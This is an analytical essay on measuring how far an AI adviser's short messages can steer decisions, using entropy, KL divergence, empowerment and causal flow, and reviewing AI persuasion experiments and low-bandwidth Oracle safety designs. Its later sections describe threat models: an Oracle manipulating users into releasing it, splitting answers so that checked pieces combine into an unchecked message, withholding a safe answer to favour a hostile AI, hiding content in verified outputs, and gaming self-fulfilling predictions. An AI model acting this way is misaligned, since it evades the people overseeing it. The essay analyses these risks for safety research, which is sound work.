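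Suppose an observer had thought the court equally likely to count the disputed ballot for Yancey, which would tie the race and send it to a draw, or to leave it out, which would make Simonds the winner. Simonds then had a 75% chance of winning, so the result had 0.81 bits of entropy. The ruling would reduce this by 0.31 bits on average, but the actual ruling increased it to 1 bit. The draw removed that bit. Control of the chamber depended on the draw only because the other 99 seats had split so evenly.

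If 23,216 voters each decided by coin toss, they would tie about once in 190 elections. If support could instead fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, a tie would happen about once in 4,600. The wider election suggests that voters did swing together. Republicans had held nearly two thirds of the House before Democratic gains erased almost all of that majority, according to WGBH.

### How far an AI system can move voters

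An adviser without a ballot can still change how other people vote. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the most persuasive configuration could shift opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. That configuration also made the models less accurate.

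Opinions about candidates moved less, at least in the United States. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). About a third of the effect remained a month later. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in 25 US participants switched to the candidate the chatbot supported, compared with about one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. These experiments measured stated intentions, and David Rand, a senior author of the research, warned in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that intentions are not the same as votes.

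Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In the first, conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Conversations against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement the researchers had tested earlier. The conversations required more attention than the videos, which lasted a minute at most, so the models' arguments may not explain the whole difference.

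In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. If someone who initially opposed the position is equally likely to have talked to an AI system or a human persuader, learning which it was removes only about 0.015 to 0.046 bits of uncertainty about whether that person now supports it.

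The same researchers limited an AI system to replies of about 51 words, sent at the speed of a human writer. Replies in the first study, which had no such limit, averaged 294 words. The restricted system did no better than debaters with extra coaching, but it had about 70% of the unrestricted system's effect on attitudes.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might therefore affect an election more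 by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents. Its purpose may matter too. Macdonald (2026) reports that a chatbot that explained party positions improved people's knowledge of the issues they cared about by about 13 percentage points but had little effect on how they intended to vote.

Small effects on individual voters can add up. Suppose an adviser raises the chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% for half of the voters in a population of one million, while the other half stay at 50%. Without knowing which half a voter belongs to, the chance of a yes vote is 55%, and the ballot has 0.9928 bits of entropy. Knowing the voter's half reduces the average entropy to 0.9855 bits. This is a difference of only about 0.007 bits per voter, but expected support has risen by five percentage points, or 50,000 votes.

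If the voters decide independently, chance moves the total by only about 500 votes, so a yes is practically certain. If the adviser is equally likely to choose either side and persuades people to vote that way, a single ballot again gives only about 0.007 bits of information about the adviser's choice, while the result gives almost a full bit. If instead all voters are subject to a shared swing of up to ten points in either direction, the same campaign raises the chance of a yes only from 50% to 75%.

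The adviser also has to reach the voters. If it reaches only 10,000 of the million, it gains 1,000 votes on average. The group of 2,000 gained the same number by fixing its ballots at yes, since half would have been yes anyway. The adviser's side would win 97.7% of the time among coin-tossers but only 50.5% of the time with the shared swing. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to talk to the AI system, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside a survey.

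## Where entropy reduction and steering come apart

A campaign that persuades half of a million voters shares almost no information with any single ballot, but it shares nearly a full bit with the result. Entropy reduction therefore reflects the campaign's influence when we measure it on the result. Sometimes no choice of variable helps, because a message can control a decision without sharing any information with it, or match a decision perfectly without affecting it.

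### Four hard cases

Suppose an adviser always says "deploy" and the directors always do as it says. If it ever said "refuse", they would refuse. An observer who knows the adviser's habit learns nothing from the message, so the absolute reduction is zero. The decision has no entropy either, so the fractional reduction is 0/0. The adviser nevertheless has complete control. (The before-and-after reduction may be a full bit, which Touchette and Lloyd's theorem would attribute to a blind action.)

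Another adviser stays silent on 1,023 occasions out of 1,024, and the board keeps its current system. On the other occasion the adviser says "deploy", and the board deploys. Silence counts as a message here because the directors act on it. The message removes all the uncertainty about the board's decision, but that is only about 0.011 bits on average.

Suppose a forecaster has seen the directors' signed instructions to their lawyer, and seals a correct prediction of the board's decision in an envelope before the meeting. For an outsider who gives deployment even odds, opening the envelope removes 1 bit, or 100%, of the entropy. Reading the advice of an adviser whom the board always obeys can remove the same amount. But the directors would have made the same decision if the forecaster had written the opposite.

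Finally, suppose the board would refuse 99 proposals in 100 on its own, but an adviser says "deploy" and the board deploys. An outsider who expected the adviser to be as reluctant as the board would have given deployment a 1% chance. For that outsider, the decision had 0.081 bits of entropy, and the adviser's message removed all of it.

| Case | Absolute reduction | Fractional reduction | Would another message have changed the decision? |
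|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who always says "deploy" | 0 bits | undefined | Yes |
| Adviser who speaks once in 1,024 occasions | 0.011 bits | 100% | Yes |
| Forecaster with a sealed prediction | 1 bit | 100% | No |
| Reluctant board and one word | 0.081 bits | 100% | Yes |

An outsider learns only 0.081 bits on average from hearing the reluctant board's decision, because most of its decisions are refusals, which have a surprise of 0.0145 bits each. A deployment has a surprise of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The average is easy to confuse with this larger figure, but it measures how much uncertainty there was to resolve, while the 6.64 bits measure how unlikely the result that the adviser brought about was.

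### What the average hides

KL divergence lets us examine messages one at a time. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂ (P(m)/Q(m)).

If outcomes really follow P, this is how much more surprising they are, on average, to someone who believes Q than to someone who believes P. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use the fact that mutual information is an average of such divergences. For an adviser's message, this means

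I(A;M) = Σ p(a) D(P(M|a)‖P(M)).

Each message a changes an observer's probabilities from P(M) to P(M|a). The divergence between these two distributions is never negative, even when the message leaves the observer less certain, as did the test result that incriminated a defendant and brought the judge to even odds.

For the adviser who rarely speaks, "deploy" has a divergence of 10 bits and silence about 0.0014 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, they contribute 0.0098 and 0.0014 bits, which add up to the 0.011 in the table. The average is small because the adviser sends the decisive message less than once per thousand occasions.

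There is a different problem with the adviser who always says "deploy". The comparison distribution P(M) already includes the adviser's habits. An observer who knows them expects deployment, so the message doesn't change that expectation and its divergence is zero. The more reliably an adviser pursues one result, the less information its messages share with that result.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, find the same thing for agents that act repeatedly. They use directed information, a version of mutual information for actions that respond to earlier events. Once we know a deterministic agent's goal, its actions generate no directed information, however successful it is. Generating the most directed information would require acting randomly, which is a poor way to pursue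 a goal.

The entropy reduction also depends on whether the observer knows the adviser's goal. An observer who thinks the adviser equally likely to favour deployment or refusal would learn 1 bit from its first message. That bit measures the observer's initial uncertainty about the goal, so the observer wouldn't learn it again at a second meeting.

### Measuring steering from a baseline

We can compare the adviser with a separate baseline instead of its own average. Let P be the actual distribution and Q the baseline. The steering of an outcome M is then D(P(M)‖Q(M)), the distance in bits from the baseline distribution of M to its actual distribution.

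The data-processing inequality has a version for this quantity. It requires that P and Q differ only in how the adviser chooses its messages, so that the world responds to any given message in the same way under both. The chain rule lets us expand the divergence for the message and the outcome together in two ways:

D(P(A,M)‖Q(A,M)) = D(P(A)‖Q(A)) + D(P(M|A)‖Q(M|A))

D(P(A,M)‖Q(A,M)) = D(P(M)‖Q(M)) + D(P(A|M)‖Q(A|M)).

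The conditional terms are averages over the actual distribution P. The last term of the first line is zero, because the world responds to each message in the same way. The last term of the second line is never negative. Therefore

D(P(M)‖Q(M)) ≤ D(P(A)‖Q(A)).

The outcome can't be further from its baseline than the message is from the message's baseline. The same argument applies to every later step, so steering can only stay the same or shrink along the way.

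When a message is limited to k bits, the convenient baseline is an adviser who picks one of the 2^k possible messages uniformly at random. The right-hand side is then k − H(A), which is at most k, so a k-bit adviser cannot steer any outcome by more than k bits from this baseline. The adviser can make an outcome certain only if random messages would have produced it with a probability of at least 2^−k, which is about one in a million for twenty bits.

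An adviser who always says "deploy" has 0 bits of mutual information with the decision but scores a full bit on this measure, since a random answer would have led to deployment only half the time. An adviser who tosses a coin shares 1 bit with the decision but does not steer it. When the board always obeys a one-bit adviser, the mutual information and the steering add up to 1 bit. For example, an adviser who says "deploy" nine times in ten shares 0.47 bits with the decision and steers it by 0.53.

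### How one word can be worth 6.6 bits

If the reluctant board obeys a one-bit adviser, random messages would make it deploy half the time, so the word "deploy" steers the decision by 1 bit. But the directors may want to compare the decision with what they would have done without an adviser. The probability of deployment would then have been 1%, so the steering is 6.64 bits, although the message is still a single binary digit.

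This does not violate the inequality, because its condition fails. Without an adviser, the directors have no message to respond to and decide by debating among themselves, so the two worlds differ in how the board decides as well as in what the adviser says. We could try to restore the condition by treating silence as an extra message, the only one in the baseline. But the message "deploy" then has a baseline probability of zero, so D(P(A)‖Q(A)) is infinite and the inequality sets no limit.

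The 6.64 bits split into two parts. The directors' agreement to obey a one-bit message would have raised the chance of deployment from 1% to 50% even if the message were random. This accounts for log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The adviser's choice of message then raised the chance from 50% to 100%, which accounts for the remaining bit. If the chance had started at one in a million, the total would be 19.9 bits, but the adviser's choice would still account for only one of them. The k-bit bound applies to the choice of message, not to the agreement to obey it.

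### Objections to the choice of baseline

Random messages make the theorem useful, but they are a strange description of what would otherwise happen. An adviser who goes home sends the board no answer rather than a random one. The random baseline also makes the bound almost obvious. If every message already had a probability of at least 2^−k, so did whatever result the adviser's message brings about.

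The messages of an ordinary adviser might be a more realistic baseline. If ordinary advisers say "deploy" to one proposal in ten, an adviser who always says it steers the decision by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits with one binary digit. Whenever the baseline makes some messages less likely than others, a k-bit adviser can steer by more than k bits by sending the least likely one.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts or someone takes a default action. One commenter replied that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of steering should reflect the difference. But to assign the right default probabilities, we would already need to know what makes a taco easy or hard to get in each place.

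Another commenter objected that probabilities depend on what people know. Someone who understands an adviser well is never surprised by its success, so the adviser might seem to steer nothing. The reply was to calculate the surprise as if there were no adviser, even when we know there is one. But the result still depends on what people know about the board. Suppose a journalist thinks the board had a 50% chance of deploying without advice, while a director puts the chance at 1%. The same word from the adviser then steers the decision by 1 bit under the journalist's estimate and 6.64 bits under the director's.

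### Ranking outcomes by preference

KL divergence also doesn't depend on whether anybody wanted the result. The adviser who speaks once in 1,024 occasions steers the board 0.99 bits away from the random baseline, almost entirely towards keeping its current system. This is a success for the adviser only if the adviser prefers that system.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) includes preferences in the measure. He divides the total number of outcomes by the number that the agent ranks at least as highly as the one it got, then takes the base-2 logarithm. The second-best of eight outcomes is therefore worth log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, one can add up their default probabilities instead of counting them.

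If the default is how the board usually decides, an adviser who wants deployment and gets it has 6.64 bits of optimization power, while one who wants a refusal and gets it has only 0.0145 bits, because the board would almost certainly have refused anyway. If the adviser wanted a refusal but the board deployed, the optimization power is zero, because deployment is the worst outcome for the adviser and every outcome is at least as good as that, but the KL divergence is still 6.64 bits.

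Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that will either save or destroy the world, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of its entropy. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat. As with the two swapped coins, uncertainty has moved from a variable people care about to one they don't. If both settings are equally likely, the optimization power is one bit, the same as for a switch that controls a lamp.

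The measure ignores stakes because it uses only the order of the outcomes. Coming second out of three counts the same whether the second outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways to include how much better one outcome is than another, and finds problems with both. Adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can change the result of one. The other doubles the number of bits when all the utilities (numerical values of the outcomes) double, although doubling them doesn't change any choice between actions.

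The measure also doesn't identify who caused the outcome. If the forecaster happens to want the decision that the directors have already made, it gets the same credit as an adviser who brought that decision about. Yudkowsky treats a high value as evidence that something has been steering events, but a commenter pointed out that it isn't always. If any agent capable of steering would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no such agent was involved, even though the probability of doing that well by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

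### Counting the messages an adviser never sends

To recognise the power of the adviser who always says "deploy", we have to consider what would happen if it said something else. Empowerment does this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. In symbols, channel capacity is

C = max I(A;M), over all distributions p(a).

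Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, which often do better by keeping their options open. In Othello, for example, players improved when they began to value the number of moves available to them. Empowerment is defined for an agent that can choose any actions regardless of the state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues allow other later variables to replace the sensor, so we can use the board's decision instead.

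Empowerment, like Hoel's effective information, doesn't depend on how often an adviser actually uses each message. The adviser who always says "deploy" therefore has an empowerment of 1 bit, and so do the adviser who rarely speaks and the one the reluctant board obeys.

Ji and colleagues call this maximum potential empowerment, and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the information that a particular way of acting actually transmits. A hiker at the top of a mountain has many trails to choose from, and exercises that control only by going down one of them. They also prove that potential empowerment equals the smallest possible worst-case divergence. For an adviser's messages, the corresponding formula is

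C = min over Q of max over a of D(P(M|a)‖Q).

To use it, we choose a baseline, find the message that moves the outcome furthest from that baseline, and then adjust the baseline to make this greatest distance as small as possible. For an obedient board, the best baseline is even odds, which puts both answers 1 bit away. If we instead use the reluctant board's own habits as the baseline, "refuse" is 0.0145 bits away and "deploy" is 6.64 bits away. Capacity can never show the 6.64 bits because it always uses the baseline that minimizes the greatest distance.

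Capacity is also difficult to estimate from records. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence, and prefer the former, partly because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur. The adviser who always says "deploy" is an extreme example. The records would look the same whether the directors followed the advice or deployed every system regardless, but the capacity would be 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to get the adviser to say "refuse", or know how the directors decide. For the adviser who speaks once in 1,024 occasions, a thousand meetings would provide about one example.

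### Separating influence from correlation

If we calculated capacity from observed frequencies, the forecaster would also score 1 bit, because its prediction always matches the decision. We need to know what would happen if someone changed the prediction.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracking water through a river system. Hydrologists add a dye that does not occur naturally in the river and see where it turns up. For information, the equivalent is to set a variable from outside, which cuts its connection to whatever normally determines it. Writing p(m|do(a)) for the probability of outcome m when someone sets the message to a, the information flow from message to outcome is

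I(A→M) = Σ p(a) Σ p(m|do(a)) log₂ [p(m|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(m|do(a′))].

Information flow is mutual information with interventions in place of observations. The forecaster's flow is zero because the chance of deployment stays the same whatever someone puts in the envelope. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two variables copy the same coin toss. They share 1 bit of information, but the flow between them is zero because setting one has no effect on the other. The directors' signed instructions correspond to the coin toss, and the forecast and the decision correspond to the two copies.

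Information flow still weights each message by how often the adviser sends it, so an adviser who never varies its message scores zero again. We can solve both problems by calculating capacity from the interventional probabilities.

| Case | Information flow | Capacity under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who always says "deploy" | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Adviser who speaks once in 1,024 occasions | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
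| Forecaster with a sealed prediction | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reluctant board and one word | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |

The average causal effect, which Janzing and colleagues discuss, is a simpler measure for yes-or-no decisions and does not use bits. It is the probability of deployment when someone sets the message to "deploy", minus the probability when someone sets it to "refuse" (or to silence, for the adviser who rarely speaks). The effect is 1 for each of the three advisers and 0 for the forecaster. If the decider follows the message with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin, the effect is q.

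### Influence without control

Even when capacity is calculated from interventions, it can be zero for a message that affects the decision, if the effect depends on something hidden. Suppose the chair tosses a fair coin in private, and the board deploys if the adviser says "deploy" and the coin lands heads, or if the adviser says "refuse" and it lands tails. Changing the message would change the decision every time. But each message leads to deployment half the time, so the information flow, the capacity and the average causal effect are all zero.

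Janzing and colleagues use a similar example to criticise information flow, and propose a different measure. They imagine cutting the connection between message and decision, and feeding the board a random message drawn with the same frequencies as the adviser's. The strength of the connection is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. If the adviser says "deploy" and "refuse" equally often, the strength is 1 bit for the board with the secret coin. But if the adviser never varies its message, the random message is always the same as the adviser's, so the strength is zero.

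Whether zero is the wrong answer for the secret coin depends on what we want to know. The adviser affects every decision, but it can't get the one it wants without seeing the coin. If it sees the coin, it has complete control. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent's empowerment can increase when it knows more about its surroundings, and here seeing the coin raises the adviser's empowerment from 0 bits to 1. So when we measure steering, we have to specify what the adviser knows as well as what it can say.

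### Control that nobody needs

A large capacity may consist of control over things that don't matter. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls will work. If the robot enables seven switches irrelevant to all four goals, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the switches or do nothing), so the capacity is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. If it enables the controls that let the person achieve any of the goals, the capacity is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's capacity would therefore enable the switches, and the person could achieve none of the goals.

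Mutual information does no better, because it does not depend on whether people get the result they intended. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. One delivers the intended result 90% of the time. The other swaps the two results, so the person never gets the intended one. Both interfaces have 0.9 bits of mutual information between the person's goal and the result.

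Ji and colleagues do find a link between information and usefulness. When there are finitely many states and nobody knows in advance which will be valuable, an agent with more empowerment has a higher guaranteed minimum for how well it can adapt to whatever is rewarded. An agent with less empowerment can still do better, however. The guarantee also fails if some states are known to matter more than others, or if states vary continuously, because an agent can then have unlimited empowerment over differences that hardly affect its reward.

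Suppose an adviser could set only the last two digits of next year's revenue, measured in cents. It would have a capacity of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but it couldn't change the total by as much as a dollar. An adviser that controls the deployment decision has a capacity of only 1 bit.

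## Does a limit on output bits rule out decisive steering?

If one bit is enough to control the deployment decision, nobody can take that control away by shortening the adviser's messages, short of silencing it. A low limit on bits still sounds reassuring, and the reasoning might go like this:

1. The adviser can send at most k bits, and k is small.
2. Its message therefore shares at most k bits with any later outcome.
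3. Steering an outcome decisively means removing a large amount of entropy.
4. The adviser therefore cannot steer any outcome decisively.

This is a reconstruction of a tempting inference, and none of the authors discussed below defends it in this form.

### A premise with two readings

Premise 2 is the data-processing inequality, and it is correct on average as long as k counts everything the adviser can vary. An adviser who can answer yes or no at any minute of a given hour has 120 possible messages, or nearly 7 bits. Fixing the delivery time reduces this to one bit. Silence also counts as a message, so an adviser who can say yes, say no or decline to answer has about 1.58 bits.

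The word "large" in premise 3 is ambiguous. If it means a large number of bits, the premise is false for every yes-or-no outcome, because such an outcome has at most one bit of entropy to remove. If it means a large share of the outcome's entropy, the premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a decision may have only one bit of entropy, and an adviser limited to one bit can remove all of it.

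The argument is persuasive because people tend to compare the adviser's bits with the entropy of the whole world rather than with the far smaller entropy of the board's decision. The bits are a minute share of the world's entropy, so people easily conclude that the adviser's influence on the decision is just as small.

The argument fails even if it is applied only to outcomes with many bits. Suppose the company will adopt one of 1,024 equally likely budgets. A one-bit adviser can remove only a tenth of that entropy, so it cannot choose the budget. But if half of the budgets pay for the new system, the adviser's bit can determine whether the company adopts one of those, while chance settles the other nine bits. If the directors care only about the new system, the adviser has then decided everything that matters to them.

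### The low-bandwidth Oracle

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a more careful way to use a limit on bits. They assumed that an Oracle, an AI system confined to answering questions, might still try to manipulate its users into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. Its reward also depends only on a single episode, which runs from the question to the scoring of the answer. *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such systems, adds the condition that nobody asks the Oracle anything else before the episode ends. An Oracle whose only goal is its reward for the current answer has no reason to give a worse one to gain influence later.

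In this design, the number of bits matters mainly because it determines how many answers people have to check. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, the work grows as follows:

| Bits in the answer | Permitted answers | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | about 5 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 171 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 175,000 hours |

The last row amounts to more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Armstrong and O'Rorke acknowledged a related drawback. If people are unsure how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous, they may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

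Checking the text of an answer is not enough, though. "Yes" would pass any inspection of its wording because it contains no malicious code or clever argument, but whether it is a safe reply to "Should we deploy?" depends on the system and on what the board will do next.

A short list of possible answers also does not prevent an answer from making itself true. *Contest* accepts that the low-bandwidth Oracle's answer is a self-confirming prediction, and relies on the small number of answers to limit the damage. Rubi and Johannes, who studied oracles in the SERI MATS research training programme, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. An accuracy score therefore gives no reason to prefer the prediction that is better for people. The oracle needs only one bit to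 determine which way the market moves.

Scoring can even reward an oracle for choosing a particular self-fulfilling prediction. In another of their examples, announcing an 80% chance of an event makes 80% the true probability, while announcing 30% makes 30% true. An oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, which makes the event much more likely than announcing 30% would. It does so because the event is then easier to predict, with an entropy of 0.72 bits rather than 0.88.

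A commenter on *Contest* raised a different problem. Suppose the permitted answers are courses of action, and one of them would happen to stop a hostile AI system that is about to emerge. If that system would give the Oracle the highest possible reward, the Oracle will recommend a different course of action. Each option might look harmless to the people who checked the list, because the harm comes from failing to stop the hostile system.

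The single-episode condition is meant to keep such motives short-lived, but it is hard to verify that an oracle meets it. An oracle that optimizes its accuracy over many questions may behave just like one that optimizes only for the current question, as long as its answers during training cannot affect what comes later. Rubi and Johannes thought it plausible that training would produce the second kind by default, but wrote that current methods could neither guarantee this nor test for it.

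### When safe answers add up

Armstrong and O'Rorke also warned against combining answers. Suppose people have checked all 32 five-bit messages and are confident that each is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Together, the two Oracles can produce 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. If people can't score the first half until they have the second, each Oracle may supply half of a message that persuades its readers to release them both.

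Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed checking and rewarding the first answer, shutting that Oracle down, and only then running the second. This works if people can verify each half separately, so they recommended questions that break down into small parts that can each be checked alone. The method is less useful for a decision like deployment, where people may find out whether the advice was good only after acting on it.

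The information in separate messages adds up even when the adviser has no plan of its own. In a comment on the website LessWrong, spenser n imagined someone who wants a program for taking over the world and asks an Oracle whether its first bit is 1, then the second, and so on to the end. A one-kilobyte program would take 8,192 yes-or-no questions, all within the limit of one bit per answer, and a computer asking one per second could finish in under two and a half hours.

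The data-processing inequality still applies to the whole series, but k is now the total number of bits sent. An adviser who answers one yes-or-no question a day sends 365 bits in a year. The adviser could settle a different binary decision each day, or use the whole year's answers to convey one longer message.

### Limiting choice instead of length

More recent proposals for AI systems that only make predictions do not rely on short answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that an oracle's answers affect the world by informing its users' decisions, which would be worrying if the oracle had its own goals. It proposes training a "Scientist AI" to have none.

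*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for this design. Its Predictor estimates the probability that statements are true, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use a prediction. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if giving it raises the predicted risk of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a threshold. The guardrail can therefore block a one-digit answer and release a long one.

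Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The argument does not cover honest mistakes or misuse by people. It is least reassuring for a deployment decision that depends on one answer, because one or two errors may be enough to make that decision go wrong.

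The design does not prevent a prediction from settling a decision. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the surrounding system compares the Predictor's forecasts with preset safety thresholds before allowing the deployment. The forecasts may have many digits, but the decision depends only on whether they meet the thresholds, which is one bit. The design is supposed to protect against steering by giving the Predictor no incentive to prefer either result.

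Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the problem with an oracle is its freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true. He doesn't object to its influence as such, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10% would make 10% the true chance, and the same goes for 80% and 90%. Choosing among these three answers takes less than 1.6 bits, but it decides whether the company will probably fail or probably succeed.

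Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the chance that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Even if the founder then focuses on only part of the final set, the true chance will still lie within the full set. In a numerical version of the example, the chance without an answer is 40%. The resulting set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because repeated announcements starting from 40% move the chance downwards. A variant of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. The designers, rather than the oracle, have to choose between the two rules.

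The length of a message sets only an upper limit on the oracle's freedom. An answer that follows such a rule could be thousands of bits long and still leave the oracle no choice, while a "yes" gives it a full bit of choice if "no" would have been just as acceptable. The rule depends on good estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain them.

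*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* comes closest to the reassuring argument. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for checking an AI system's outputs against a formal definition of safety before anyone uses them. Critics worried that a highly intelligent system could hide dangerous effects inside an output that passes the check (steganography). The post replies that people could also demand a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only supply that solution or decline, so its "causal power" is at most one bit. If requiring uniqueness is too strict, people could limit the entropy of the system's choice among acceptable solutions.

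This answers the worry about hidden messages well, and the post does not claim that one bit is always harmless. Suppose an electricity company needs a new schedule by noon to avoid a blackout. The AI system can't hide a message in a unique, verified schedule, but it can cause the blackout by withholding it, unless the company has a safe schedule in reserve.

### What a short message cannot do

A limit on output bits does protect against some dangers. Suppose an adviser wants an engineer to build a machine whose design is 1,000 bits long, and the engineer has no reason to think any design of that length is more likely than another. If the adviser can send only 20 bits, it has about a million possible messages. The engineer makes one best guess per message, so the guesses cover at most about a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs. The chance of hitting the right design is therefore at most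 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁹⁵.

Most software is far longer than 1,000 bits, so an AI system could not use a few short answers to send out a copy of itself or the code of an unfamiliar computer virus. It could not send a long persuasive argument either, although experiments have produced conflicting results on how much less advice influences people when it comes without reasons.

A limit on output bits protects the receiver only if the receiver doesn't already have what the adviser wants to convey. *Contest* gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The Oracle names one team, the funders pick another at random, and they reward the Oracle if its team has done better after a year. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits. Each project may have hundreds of pages of plans, but the Oracle doesn't have to send any of them.

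A receiver with a computer can also turn a short message into something long that nobody has seen before. For instance, the message might specify which of a million starting points to use in an automated search for new designs. For a given receiver and search, 20 bits can lead to at most about a million results, but there is no limit on how long or elaborate each can be.

### Who did the steering?

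Some people would accept that the adviser's answer decides the outcome but say that whoever built the switch did the steering. A commenter discussing *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023), a post about how much control a little knowledge can give, took this view and imagined a button that opens or closes several doors at once. On this view, building the switch took a great deal of optimisation because it narrowed the possible futures to two, and the switch itself then has only one bit of optimisation power.

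If each of 100 doors could be open or closed independently, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Wiring all the doors to one button leaves two patterns, which removes 99 of the 100 bits of entropy, and setting the button's position removes the last. Similarly, most of the reluctant board's 6.64 bits came from its agreement to obey the adviser.

This is a reasonable claim about credit only if credit is measured in bits. Suppose an engineer connected the doors so that people could escape from a fire, and the adviser opens them to let thieves in. The engineer contributed 99 bits and the adviser one, but most people would blame the adviser for the theft. They might also blame the engineer if she should have foreseen it. Blame depends on what each of them knew and intended, which entropy doesn't measure.

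The defence gives no reassurance about consequences. Once the button exists, the thieves get in if the adviser says "open" and stay out if it says "close", no matter how much work went into the wiring. The defence does show that the builders have a chance to limit the harm. They could connect the button to a single door, or require a guard to press a second button. These safeguards are less reliable if the same adviser told the builders how to do the wiring, because its earlier messages then helped create the button that its next message will control.

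### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth, whose question prompted dr s's post, asked how much more control a system gains by observing something before it acts. He conjectured that each bit it observes adds at most one bit of optimisation, and then gave a counterexample.

In one example, a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The system submits a guess at the password together with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. A system that knows nothing about the password has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average it can send only about a billionth of a bit. If it knows the password, it can send a million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge add almost a million bits of control. dr s summarises the answer to the original question by saying that one bit of observation can allow "arbitrarily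 many" bits of optimisation.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. The theorem's term for blind actions covers every starting point, including one where the controller already has the channel's password, so that term alone allows for the full million bits.

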